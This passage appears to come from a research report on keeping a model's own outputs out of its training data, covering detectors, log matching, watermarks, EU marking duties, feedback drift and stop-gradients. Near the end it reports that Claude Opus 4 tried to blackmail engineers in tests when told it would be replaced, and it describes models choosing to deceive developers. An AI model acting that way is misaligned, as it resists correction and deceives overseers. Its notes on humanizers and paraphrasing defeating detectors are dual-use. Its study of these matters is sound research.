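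Detectors may also remove text that non-native speakers wrote without a model. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes tests of seven detectors in which more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers were misclassified as AI-generated. Results now depend heavily on the detector. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), Park, Jeong and Kim ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. False positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector that only measures how highly a language model ranks each word. Professional human editing lowered one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The editing changed neither the authors nor the subject matter, so the detectors must have been responding to style. A predictor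 trained on data filtered this way would have fewer examples of non-native writing and would predict it less well.

### What a filter leaves behind

The share of AI text that remains after filtering is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of the corpus that models wrote, r the fraction of it that the detector catches, and f the fraction of human text that it wrongly removes. The remaining share is

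s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)(1 − f)]

Suppose that models wrote 30% of the documents in a corpus, and that a detector removes 90% of them but also wrongly removes 1% of the human-written documents. Of every 1,000 documents, 30 model-written and 693 human-written ones remain, so models wrote about 4% of what is left. If the detector catches only 60% of the model-written documents, 120 of them remain and their share is about 15%. The table repeats the calculation with catch rates from the studies above.

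| Share of AI text caught | Example | AI share of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Best detectors, fully AI-generated text | 1.3% |
| 72% | Open Pangram, English text | 10.8% |
| 36% | Open Pangram, other languages | 21.7% |
| 4% | Commercial detectors, disguised text | 29.4% |

The last row comes from a second test by Karr and colleagues, who passed AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection. Pangram and GPTZero then caught no more than about 4% of them. Few people disguise ordinary web pages this carefully, but a filter will miss almost all of the AI text from those who do.

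False positives have little effect on the AI share of the text that remains. If the detector with a 90% catch rate wrongly removed 4.5% of human text instead of 1%, that share would rise only from 4.1% to 4.3%, but the filter would discard more than four times as much human writing.

It is less clear how much a 4% share matters for steering. Where training or selection rewards steering, the size of the most rewarded distortion is roughly proportional to the benefit it brings. If that benefit is proportional to the amount of the predictor's own text in the data, cutting the share from 30% to 4% would make the distortion about seven times smaller but would not eliminate it.

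The experiments on detectors as training filters have instead aimed to prevent model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained on other models' text. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) used a detector's scores to decide how often each document should appear in the training data. This prevented collapse in two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. When the available text was half human-written and half synthetic, the method did better than training on the human text alone. So a developer concerned only with quality might want to keep some AI text, and its filter could work as intended while still letting a predictor's outputs back into its training data.

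### Matching against a developer's own logs

Consequence-blindness also does not require removing all AI text. Text from unrelated models does not feed a developer's own model outputs back into training, so the developer can keep it and remove only what its own models wrote. To do this, it needs a log of their outputs.

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna et al., 2023) proposes a way to search such a log. The developer stores every output in a database. To check a new text, a search program finds the most similar stored output, and the developer treats the text as its own model's output if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Exact copies always match, and paraphrases usually do too because they keep much of the meaning and many of the words. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, the method caught 96% to 98% of heavily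 paraphrased outputs from three models, while the best competing detector caught 38% to 56%.

Those tests used a log of only 3,000 outputs, and larger logs make chance matches more likely. As the log grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, the detection rate for paraphrases fell from 98.3% to 97.3% on text based on books and from 90.0% to 80.4% on text based on Wikipedia. A popular chatbot produces far more than 15 million outputs. The method also caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases 20 tokens long, and it needed about 50 tokens to work well.

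Storing the outputs would be manageable, since Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's outputs in 2023 would fill about 5 terabytes a month. Searching them would be harder, because one search at that scale took 130 seconds on a laptop. At that speed, checking a snapshot of 1.6 billion pages on one laptop would take about 6,600 years, so a developer would need many machines and a much faster approximate search.

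Logs create a privacy problem because they contain whatever users discussed with the model. Krishna and colleagues worried mainly about a public service that would let anyone test whether a text was in the log. A developer that only filters its own training data doesn't need such a service, but it still has to store the outputs, and it can't recognize copies of any it has deleted at a user's request. Filtering against logs can also remove human writing. If someone asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an essay, the log will contain a near copy of the essay, and the filter may discard the original.

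Log matching remains weak against repeated paraphrasing. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports that five rounds of paraphrasing can reduce its accuracy by 75%. The survey also reports uncertainty about whether the text kept its meaning. If the meaning was lost, the missed text may carry little of what the model originally wrote. Log matching will also miss human writing that a model influenced without supplying the words.

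The method fails completely for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing the results. For these, a developer could try to recognise its models' text by its style. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other developers. Several of those eight release their models' weights, so recognition by style might work least well for the companies that need it most. Opus 5.5 usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. Desai and colleagues suggest that this may be because some companies train their models on other companies' outputs. If so, removing Kimi's text along with Claude's might still be useful, because Kimi's text could carry Claude's influence back into Claude's training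 data.

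## Watermarks as a filter on training data

A watermark lets a developer recognise its models' text without keeping a log, because the evidence is in the text itself. As a model writes, the sampling software uses a secret key to bias its choice of words, which leaves a statistical pattern that readers can't see. Anyone with the key can later test pages for the pattern and drop the marked ones from a training set. Unlike detectors that need no mark, this test doesn't rely on natural differences between human and machine prose, which may shrink as models improve.

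### The green-list scheme

*BiMark* (2025) credits Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) with a pioneering scheme that divides a model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each new token. The software feeds the preceding tokens and the key into a random number generator, which puts a fraction γ of the vocabulary on the green list. The lists change with each position, so the scheme does not consistently favour any word. As *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains, the software then adds a constant δ to each green token's logit (the raw score that determines its probability) and samples as usual.

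Suppose two next words are equally likely and only one is green. With δ = 2, the probability of the green word rises from 0.5 to 0.88. If the model instead gives the red word a probability of 0.99, the same δ raises the probability of the green word only from 0.01 to 0.07. The watermark is therefore much weaker where only one word fits than where several do. A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text.

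The test requires the key but not the model. It recreates the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are green. In unmarked text, each token has a probability γ of being green, so the test statistic is

z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1−γ))

where T is the number of tokens tested, G is the number that are green and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. Chance alone would produce about γT green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. A filter removes the text if z exceeds a threshold. The table gives three cases with γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 4.

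| Text | T | G | Expected by chance | Standard deviation | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited output | 200 | 140 | 100 | 7.07 | 5.7 | Removed |
| Short output | 25 | 20 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Missed |
| Output half rewritten by a person | 200 | 120 | 100 | 7.07 | 2.8 | Missed |

The short output is 80% green, compared with 70% for the first, but 25 tokens are too few to rule out chance. In the rewritten text, the model's 100 remaining tokens include 70 green ones and the person's 100 include about 50. Real editing weakens the watermark somewhat more. The green list at each position depends on the tokens before it, so replacing a word can also change whether the next few words count as green.

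Human text around a marked passage also dilutes the pattern. If the 200 unedited tokens sit in a page with 1,800 human-written ones, the whole page scores only 1.8. Testing each passage separately would catch the marked text, but every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Human pages lost at web scale

For unmarked text, z exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 tests. If three quarters of the 1.6 billion pages in a Common Crawl snapshot contain no AI text, a threshold of 4 would wrongly remove about 38,000 human pages. The next table compares thresholds. Its last two columns give the text length at which the test has a 50% chance of detecting watermarked text, assuming 70% green tokens in unedited output and 60% after a person has rewritten half of it.

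| Threshold | Human pages wrongly removed, of 1.2 billion | Tokens needed, unedited | Tokens needed, half rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 12 million | 34 | 136 |
| 3 | 1.6 million | 56 | 225 |
| 4 | 38,000 | 100 | 400 |
| 5 | 340 | 156 | 625 |

A developer filtering training data can use a lower threshold than a teacher who might accuse a student of cheating, because losing 1% of human pages matters little when billions remain. A threshold of 2.33, which gives that error rate, would catch all three texts in the earlier table. The false positives should also be spread fairly evenly across writers, unlike those of some detectors, because the key assigns the colours without regard to style.

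These rates assume that each token's colour is independent of the others. A page that repeats a menu or slogan also repeats its colours, so the test should count each repeated phrase only once. The rates also apply to a single key. A developer that changes keys must test every page against the old ones as well, and testing against 20 keys would raise the number of pages lost at a threshold of 4 from 38,000 to about 760,000.

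### SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark. Google uses it in its Gemini chatbot. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first large-scale deployment of a text watermark of this kind.

SynthID-Text replaces the green list with a tournament. Before choosing each token, the software combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a random seed. The seed determines several scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. With three functions, the software draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. It pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one in each pair that scores higher on the first function, breaking ties at random. It then compares the four winners in pairs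 on the second function, and the remaining two on the third. The final winner becomes the next token.

One round shows why this need not distort the text. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 0.5. If the function gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its probability rises to 0.75. The opposite scores are equally likely and lower it to 0.25, and equal scores leave it at 0.5. Averaged over seeds, its probability is still 0.5, whereas adding δ to green words doesn't guarantee that the average stays the same.

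To test a text, the software recomputes the seeds and averages the scores of the words that appear:

Score(x) = (1/mT) Σ_t Σ_ℓ g_ℓ(x_t, r_t)

Here m is the number of rounds, T the number of tokens, and g_ℓ(x_t, r_t) the score that function ℓ gives to token x_t under seed r_t. The average score is about 0.5 for unmarked text and should be higher for marked text. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. More rounds add evidence, but each leaves less randomness in the choice of token, so later rounds add less.

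In a live experiment, the researchers compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses. The rates of positive and negative ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, neither of which was statistically significant. Watermarking slowed one model by 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds per token. The watermark test also needs much less computation than most detectors because it doesn't run a language model.

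Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text with its own key in 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) warns that the mark is sparse in factual passages and most code, where few words are interchangeable. If Claude only corrects a person's grammar, only the corrections can carry the mark, so a filter would probably keep the text. But a translation by Claude carries the full mark because Claude chose every word, so the filter would discard it, though some detectors let such text through.

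### Keys, rivals and open models

A developer that wants to filter out only its own models' outputs can detect them with its own watermark key. Influence that returns through rivals' models is harder to filter out, because their text carries a different watermark or none.

Without the key, an outsider may be unable to tell whether a model watermarks its text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark from its answers alone. In the tests, the model wrote a chosen number and then picked one of four fruits. If the text were watermarked, the digits just before the fruit should shift the choice in the same direction across many different sentences. The published version of this test did not detect a watermark in any of ten initial set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

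A redesigned test did find a shift. Changing the final digit moved the probability of one fruit by as much as 0.57 on Fable, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 on two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An unwatermarked Qwen model also showed a shift of 0.59. Anthropic later watermarked the two comparison models, and one of them then showed a shift as large as Fable's. This favours a watermark as the explanation, but the test is too delicate to replace a watermark key.

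Companies have good reason not to share their keys. Someone with a key could make human writing pass as a company's output, and a filter would then discard it. A detection service keeps the key private, but rivals would have to send it billions of pages, which would reveal much of their training data. They may also be unable to get access. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detector available only to eligible groups, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to selected businesses checking their own Claude outputs. Its examples don't include rivals cleaning a training set.

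*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, concludes that no marking method can work across companies unless the companies reach an agreement. Puccetti mainly proposes a central verifier, run by a trusted authority, that would check a text's signed origin record or, failing that, query each participating company's detector. The verifier is meant for people checking individual texts, and filtering training data would require it to handle whole web snapshots.

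Open-weight models are even harder to watermark because their users run the sampling software themselves and can leave the watermark out. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) tested training a model to imitate another model's watermarked text so that it would produce the watermark without special sampling. The trained models produced highly detectable watermarks, but lost them when trained further on ordinary text. Since people often adapt open models this way, a watermark in the weights would cover only some of their output at best.

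### Marking duties in the European Union

EU law now requires companies to mark AI-generated text. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, this duty, in Article 50(2) of the AI Act, has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and to systems already on the market since December 2. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the law in some other way.

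According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, the code requires signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. By February 2, 2027, they must also make their watermark detectors work together, so that users don't have to try each company's detector in turn. They could do this through a standard interface that routes queries, a readable signpost in the content that identifies the right detector, a shared detector or something comparable. This may also make it easier to filter training data, if the detection services can handle the volume.

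Adoption is uneven. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that accepted the section for providers. In September, its list did not include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Signing also doesn't show how far a company has got with watermarking text. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* guidance in September described SynthID watermarks for images and audio but mentioned none for text. Anthropic's list of models with text watermarks had grown to 19 by early December, though six older ones may not mark text reliably if a user changes the sampling settings.

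The rules for open-weight models became weaker during drafting. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* summary reports that the first draft of the code suggested encoding marks in the models' weights. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, urged the drafters to keep that measure, but Freshfields reports that the final code softened the requirements for model-level marking.

The law firm Cobalt notes that companies need not mark content that was in circulation before August 2, 2026. Most of the AI text already on the web therefore has no mark that a filter could use, and developers must rely on dates, logs or detectors to remove it. Watermarks will become more useful as marked text accumulates.

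### Traces in a trained model

A watermark can also reveal what a filter missed. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* reports that training on marked text leaves detectable traces in the new model. Marked text contains a slight excess of certain words after certain short sequences, and a model that trains on enough of it reproduces some of that excess without having the key. An auditor with the original key can test whether the new model's output contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

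Watermarked training text can leave strong traces in a model. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes the same research, reports detection with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the training text was marked. A model trained on no marked text would produce such a result less than once in 100,000 tests. The experiment fine-tuned a model on synthetic instructions, so the result may not carry over to marked pages scattered through a huge pretraining corpus.

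An auditor can detect a fainter watermark by collecting more text. If only 50.5% of the new model's output is green, 200 tokens are too few to detect it, but z should reach 4 at about 160,000 tokens. *A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection* (2025) develops tests of this kind for models that have inherited the watermark either completely or partially.

A developer could audit its own filter this way by training a model, switching off the watermark in its sampling software and testing the output with its old keys. An outsider with access only through a public service can't switch the watermark off, and an active watermark under the same key would mask an inherited one. A negative result also wouldn't prove that the data were clean. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* found that models need many examples to learn watermarks that distort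 the text very little, and Google configured SynthID-Text for Gemini to produce watermarks of this kind. Later training on ordinary text may also erase an inherited watermark.

If a rival trains a model on Claude's outputs and the model inherits a faint version of Claude's watermark, Anthropic's filter might recognise that model's text using Anthropic's key. A single web page is probably too short for this, but all the pages from one source might provide enough text.

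Watermarks could also do harm by making steering easier, because a predictor that learns its own watermark from pages the filter missed may gain another way to recognise its outputs. None of these experiments tested for this.

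## Outputs that return through people's writing and behaviour

Filters and watermarks are designed to identify text that a model wrote, so they miss a model's influence on what people write themselves. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may pick up its vocabulary or opinions. A doctor may change a treatment because of a forecast and then record the result. Journalists and researchers describe how chatbots behave, and later models train on those descriptions.

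### Words that people pick up from chatbots

The clearest evidence concerns vocabulary, because early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", far more often than people did. People may have pasted ChatGPT's writing into their own text without adopting its vocabulary, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The latest version of their study covers 737,083 hours of podcasts that a classifier rated as unscripted.

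For each word, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose combined use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than its control predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, although the rise was statistically credible for only 13.

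"Delve" later fell to 15% below its control in the same podcasts. By then, news coverage had made the word well known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. People may drop a habit once they associate it with AI, but they are less likely to notice one that nobody has publicised.

Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people noticed the pattern. The experiment was a single session, so it doesn't show how long the habit lasts.

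Other studies have also found AI-associated words becoming more common. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a moderate rise in unscripted speech and no consistent change in the words' synonyms, but left the cause open. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found a rise in both the abstracts and the talks at machine learning conferences. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports a similar rise in news writing, which is weaker evidence that people have adopted the words themselves, because journalists may have used AI to write.

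Researchers had hoped that original human language would limit how far models change when they train on one another's text. Yakura and colleagues argue that developers can no longer treat human language as independent of model outputs. Their data support this for a few dozen words, but it is still unknown whether ways of thinking spread in the same way.

### Opinions and judgements

Chatbots can change opinions too, but how much depends heavily on the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. One group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

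Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a monthly basic income by 1 percentage point, which is not distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert argument had a detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. The rarity of these mentions explains only part of the difference, because the estimated effect on people who did receive an argument was still just 0.068 standard deviations. So passing remarks in ordinary chats probably have only a small effect on what people later write.

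Writing assistants may matter more, because their suggestions go straight into text that people publish. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, which affected both their posts and their answers to a later survey. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift.

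In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to a model and back to other people. Fifty participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. A new group chose it 49.9% of the time at first, then averaged 56.3% while seeing the classifier's answers and reached 61.4% in the last block. When people took the classifier's place in the chain, the bias did not grow.

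The classifier amplified the bias because it had to choose one label for each set and the training labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time, which is the most accurate choice for a system that must pick one label. A predictor that reports probabilities could output 53% and pass on the bias without enlarging it, so some of this amplification may be avoidable.

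### Drift needs no incentive

None of these studies involved a model that gained anything by influencing people. A simple calculation shows how far such influence could go. Suppose people take a share α of some norm, such as how formally they write, from a model, and the rest from an unchanging tradition. The model learns the current norm and adds a bias b. If dₙ is the norm's distance from its starting point after n rounds, then

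dₙ₊₁ = α(dₙ + b)

and the distance settles at αb/(1 − α).

| Share α taken from the model | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10b | 0.11b | 0.11b |
| 0.5 | 0.50b | 0.88b | b |
| 0.9 | 0.90b | 2.44b | 9b |

The norm settles only because tradition keeps pulling it back. If people instead took the remaining share from what those around them currently do, the norm would move by αb every round without limit. At α = 0.1, it would move by b every ten rounds. The long-run result therefore depends on whether people keep using some standard that models have not influenced, such as older books.

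This is drift, as in Byrnes's share-price example, and b may come from any quirk of the model's data or training. The drift could become steering if one bias made people's writing more uniform and so easier to predict. A developer that kept whichever model had the lowest later loss could then select for that bias. Removing the incentive would stop the selection but not the drift.

Drift can also occur when the model adds no bias. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of N − 1 people who estimate an unknown quantity from noisy measurements and consult one model, which learns from their stated beliefs. They treat its answer as independent evidence although it partly repeats what they told it, so the group counts the same evidence many times. Let λ₁ be the weight the model gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the model's belief. If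 (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group is certain to settle on a false value. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to larger groups.

The evidence from real conversations is mixed. The range of concepts in users' messages narrowed suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed narrower, as the hypothesis predicts, but in some cases it widened over time.

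### Forecasts that change choices

Forecasts can re-enter training through what people do. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in which someone's choice is predicted before they make it. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted they would take both. The contents are fixed before the choice, so taking both always pays $1 more.

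In the first of four studies, which together had 1,305 participants, 41% took only Box B when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, 42% to 45% did so with the supposed AI, compared with 15.3% with a random mechanism. Believing that an AI had made a prediction was enough to change what people did, even though no AI had made one.

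In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction and result after each. The prediction was always "only Box B" in half the conditions and always "both" in the other half. The predictions' overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Almost all of the rise came from people whose prediction was always "both", 69.4% of whom took both boxes in the last round.

People had an ordinary reason to take both boxes, because the prediction "both" left Box B empty every time. The study therefore shows more about forecasts that alter people's payoffs than about faith in AI. It also shows how drift can lead to steering. A developer that compared the two fixed forecasts by their final accuracy would keep "both", which became accurate because it made taking only Box B worthless.

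### Medical forecasts that appear confirmed

A medical forecast can harm patients and look more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and gives the therapy only to those with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would have benefited.

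Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive with or without therapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive with therapy and 20 without it. The new policy reduces the total number of survivors from 100 to 80. Doctors often judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because withholding treatment widens the gap in survival between the two groups.

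A calibration check, which compares forecast probabilities with actual frequencies, would reveal a problem at first, because the model forecasts 40% survival for fast tumours and only 20% of those patients survive. If the hospital then retrains the model on the new records, the model will forecast 20% and the error will disappear, but the hospital will keep withholding treatment and patients will still be harmed.

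Something similar can happen when doctors forecast whether a patient will recover from a coma after cardiac arrest. According to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, withdrawal of life support is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest in the United States, and it probably follows a forecast of poor recovery. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that nobody can find out if such a forecast was wrong. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* describes hospital records in which doctors withdrew treatment from 69 patients after a forecast of poor recovery, and 68 of them died in hospital. A predictor trained on those records would learn that the forecasts were almost always right, whether or not any of the patients could have recovered.

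### Writing about AI

Models also learn from what people write about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on data that differed only in how it portrayed AI systems. They gave each model scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between an aligned action, which its developers would approve of, and a misaligned one, such as deceiving them. The researchers had added training documents about similar situations for some of the scenarios but not for the rest.

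| Training data | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and articles about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. Part of the difference between the models remained after they were trained to be helpful and safe assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made misaligned choices 34% of the time on matched scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra documents about aligned AI. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, so the harm from negative writing about AI does not simply accumulate from one model to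 the next. The tests used two-option questions and fairly small models, and the researchers trained each version only once.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes one such case, in which about 150,000 transcripts from a published safety experiment entered the model's training data. An early checkpoint sometimes treated the experiment's fictional setting as real, mentioning a chicken company that the researchers had invented. Further training removed most of this behaviour. Anthropic now puts canary strings, machine-readable markers that help developers exclude a document from training data, in the transcripts it publishes. These strings help only if publishers add them, and news sites have little reason to add them to articles about AI.

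Claude Opus 4 also sometimes tried to blackmail engineers in tests when told that it would be replaced. Anthropic, quoted in Euronews (2026), believes the original source was internet text that portrays AI as evil. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* attributes the behaviour mainly to what the model had learned before its assistant training. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail in tests from 65% to 19%. This shows that training on writing about AI can change the behaviour, but it doesn't show that text about evil AI caused it.

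These experiments tested how writing about AI affects the next model. None of them measured how much a model's conduct changes what people write about AI, which is the other half of the loop.

### Comparison groups, measurement and limits on deployment

A comparison group unexposed to a model's outputs can show what would have happened without them, and developers could train on that group's data alone. Medicine has some natural examples. *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* points to places where law, culture or religion prevents doctors from withdrawing life support, so a forecast of a poor outcome can prove wrong. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes patients whom doctors kept on life support despite such forecasts. None made an unexpected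 late recovery, which suggests the forecasts were mostly sound. But doctors did not choose these patients at random, so the group may differ from other patients. Hiding predictions at random would avoid this problem.

An unexposed group is hard to find for chatbots, because people who never use one still talk to people who do and read what they write. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a well-connected source spread its favoured word even to people who had no direct contact with it. A developer could delay a model's release in one region, but people there would stay unexposed only for a while. Detecting small effects also requires large groups. Velez and colleagues needed 2,566 survey responses to detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, and a shift half that size would need about four times as many.

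Measuring influence can tell developers which biases to correct, though it does not break the feedback loop. OpenAI's later models use "delve" less than people do, which reduces b for that word. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) warns that lists of such words go out of date quickly. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) looks instead for changes in the speed and direction of language change. For opinions, Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders should regularly ask chatbots the same questions and check for new political slants. This can reveal a slant in the answers, but not how far it has spread among their readers.

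Limits on deployment reduce α, the model's influence. A developer might keep its model from forecasting elections, for instance, or a hospital might test a forecast in a trial before letting it guide treatment. In the drift calculation, halving α from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the final distance by two thirds, from b to 0.33b. These limits also remove much of a forecast's usefulness. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for the kind of treatment policy they study, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for treatment decisions.

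## Stop-gradients: blocking the training signal through outputs

A stop-gradient is an instruction in the training code to treat a quantity as a constant, so that backpropagation computes no update through it. Filters, watermarks and limits on deployment are meant to keep a predictor's influence out of its training data, whereas a stop-gradient lets the influence in but prevents gradient updates from rewarding it.

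```
w  = 2
y1 = w * w                   # value 4, gradient 4
y2 = w * stop_gradient(w)    # value 4, gradient 2
```

Both lines produce the same value. The gradient measures how quickly that value would change if w increased. In the line for y1, both copies of w would change, which gives 2w = 4. In the line for y2, backpropagation treats the second copy as the fixed number 2, so only the first copy contributes to the gradient.

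Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that no mathematical function behaves like a stop-gradient, because a function that returns its input unchanged can't also have a slope of zero. A stop-gradient is only an instruction to the software that computes gradients, so it has no effect on any process that improves a model without using those gradients.

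Developers can put stop-gradients between the positions of a text inside a transformer, or between a prediction and its results in the world. The two uses produce different kinds of myopia.

### Between positions in a transformer

To block the gradients that attention carries back from later tokens, the code lets each position read the earlier positions' internal states but treats those states as constants:

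```
for each layer:
    for each position i:
        past   = stop_gradient(states before i)
        new[i] = process(states[i], past)
    states = new
```

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this myopic training. Write θᵢ for the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j. The ordinary gradient is

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θᵢ} ℓⱼ

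and myopic training keeps only the terms where j = i. The model can still use anything it finds in the earlier states, but training no longer shapes those states for later use.

Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried this informally. They trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, on the same data. They tuned the training settings separately for each type. At the smallest size, the myopic models did almost as well as the ordinary ones, but the gap widened as the models grew. The researchers published no figures and warned against treating the runs as strong evidence.

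Wu and colleagues took measurements to find out why a model's internal states contain information about later tokens. One explanation, which they call pre-caching, is that the model does extra computation at the current token because it will be useful for later ones. The other, "breadcrumbs", is that the computation most useful for the current token also happens to help with later ones. Myopic training removes the incentive for pre-caching, so any resulting loss of accuracy indicates how much pre-caching helps.

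They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position the model receives a random number x and usually has to repeat it, but with probability p it must instead add up sin(10x) for the previous ten positions. The easiest method is to compute each sine when its number arrives, even though it doesn't help with the current output. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to do this even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of the sines are never needed. Across the values of p tested, their loss, adjusted for p, ranged from 0.003 to 0.096. The loss for myopic models ranged from 0.97 to 1.26, and a model that always answers zero has a loss of 1.26.

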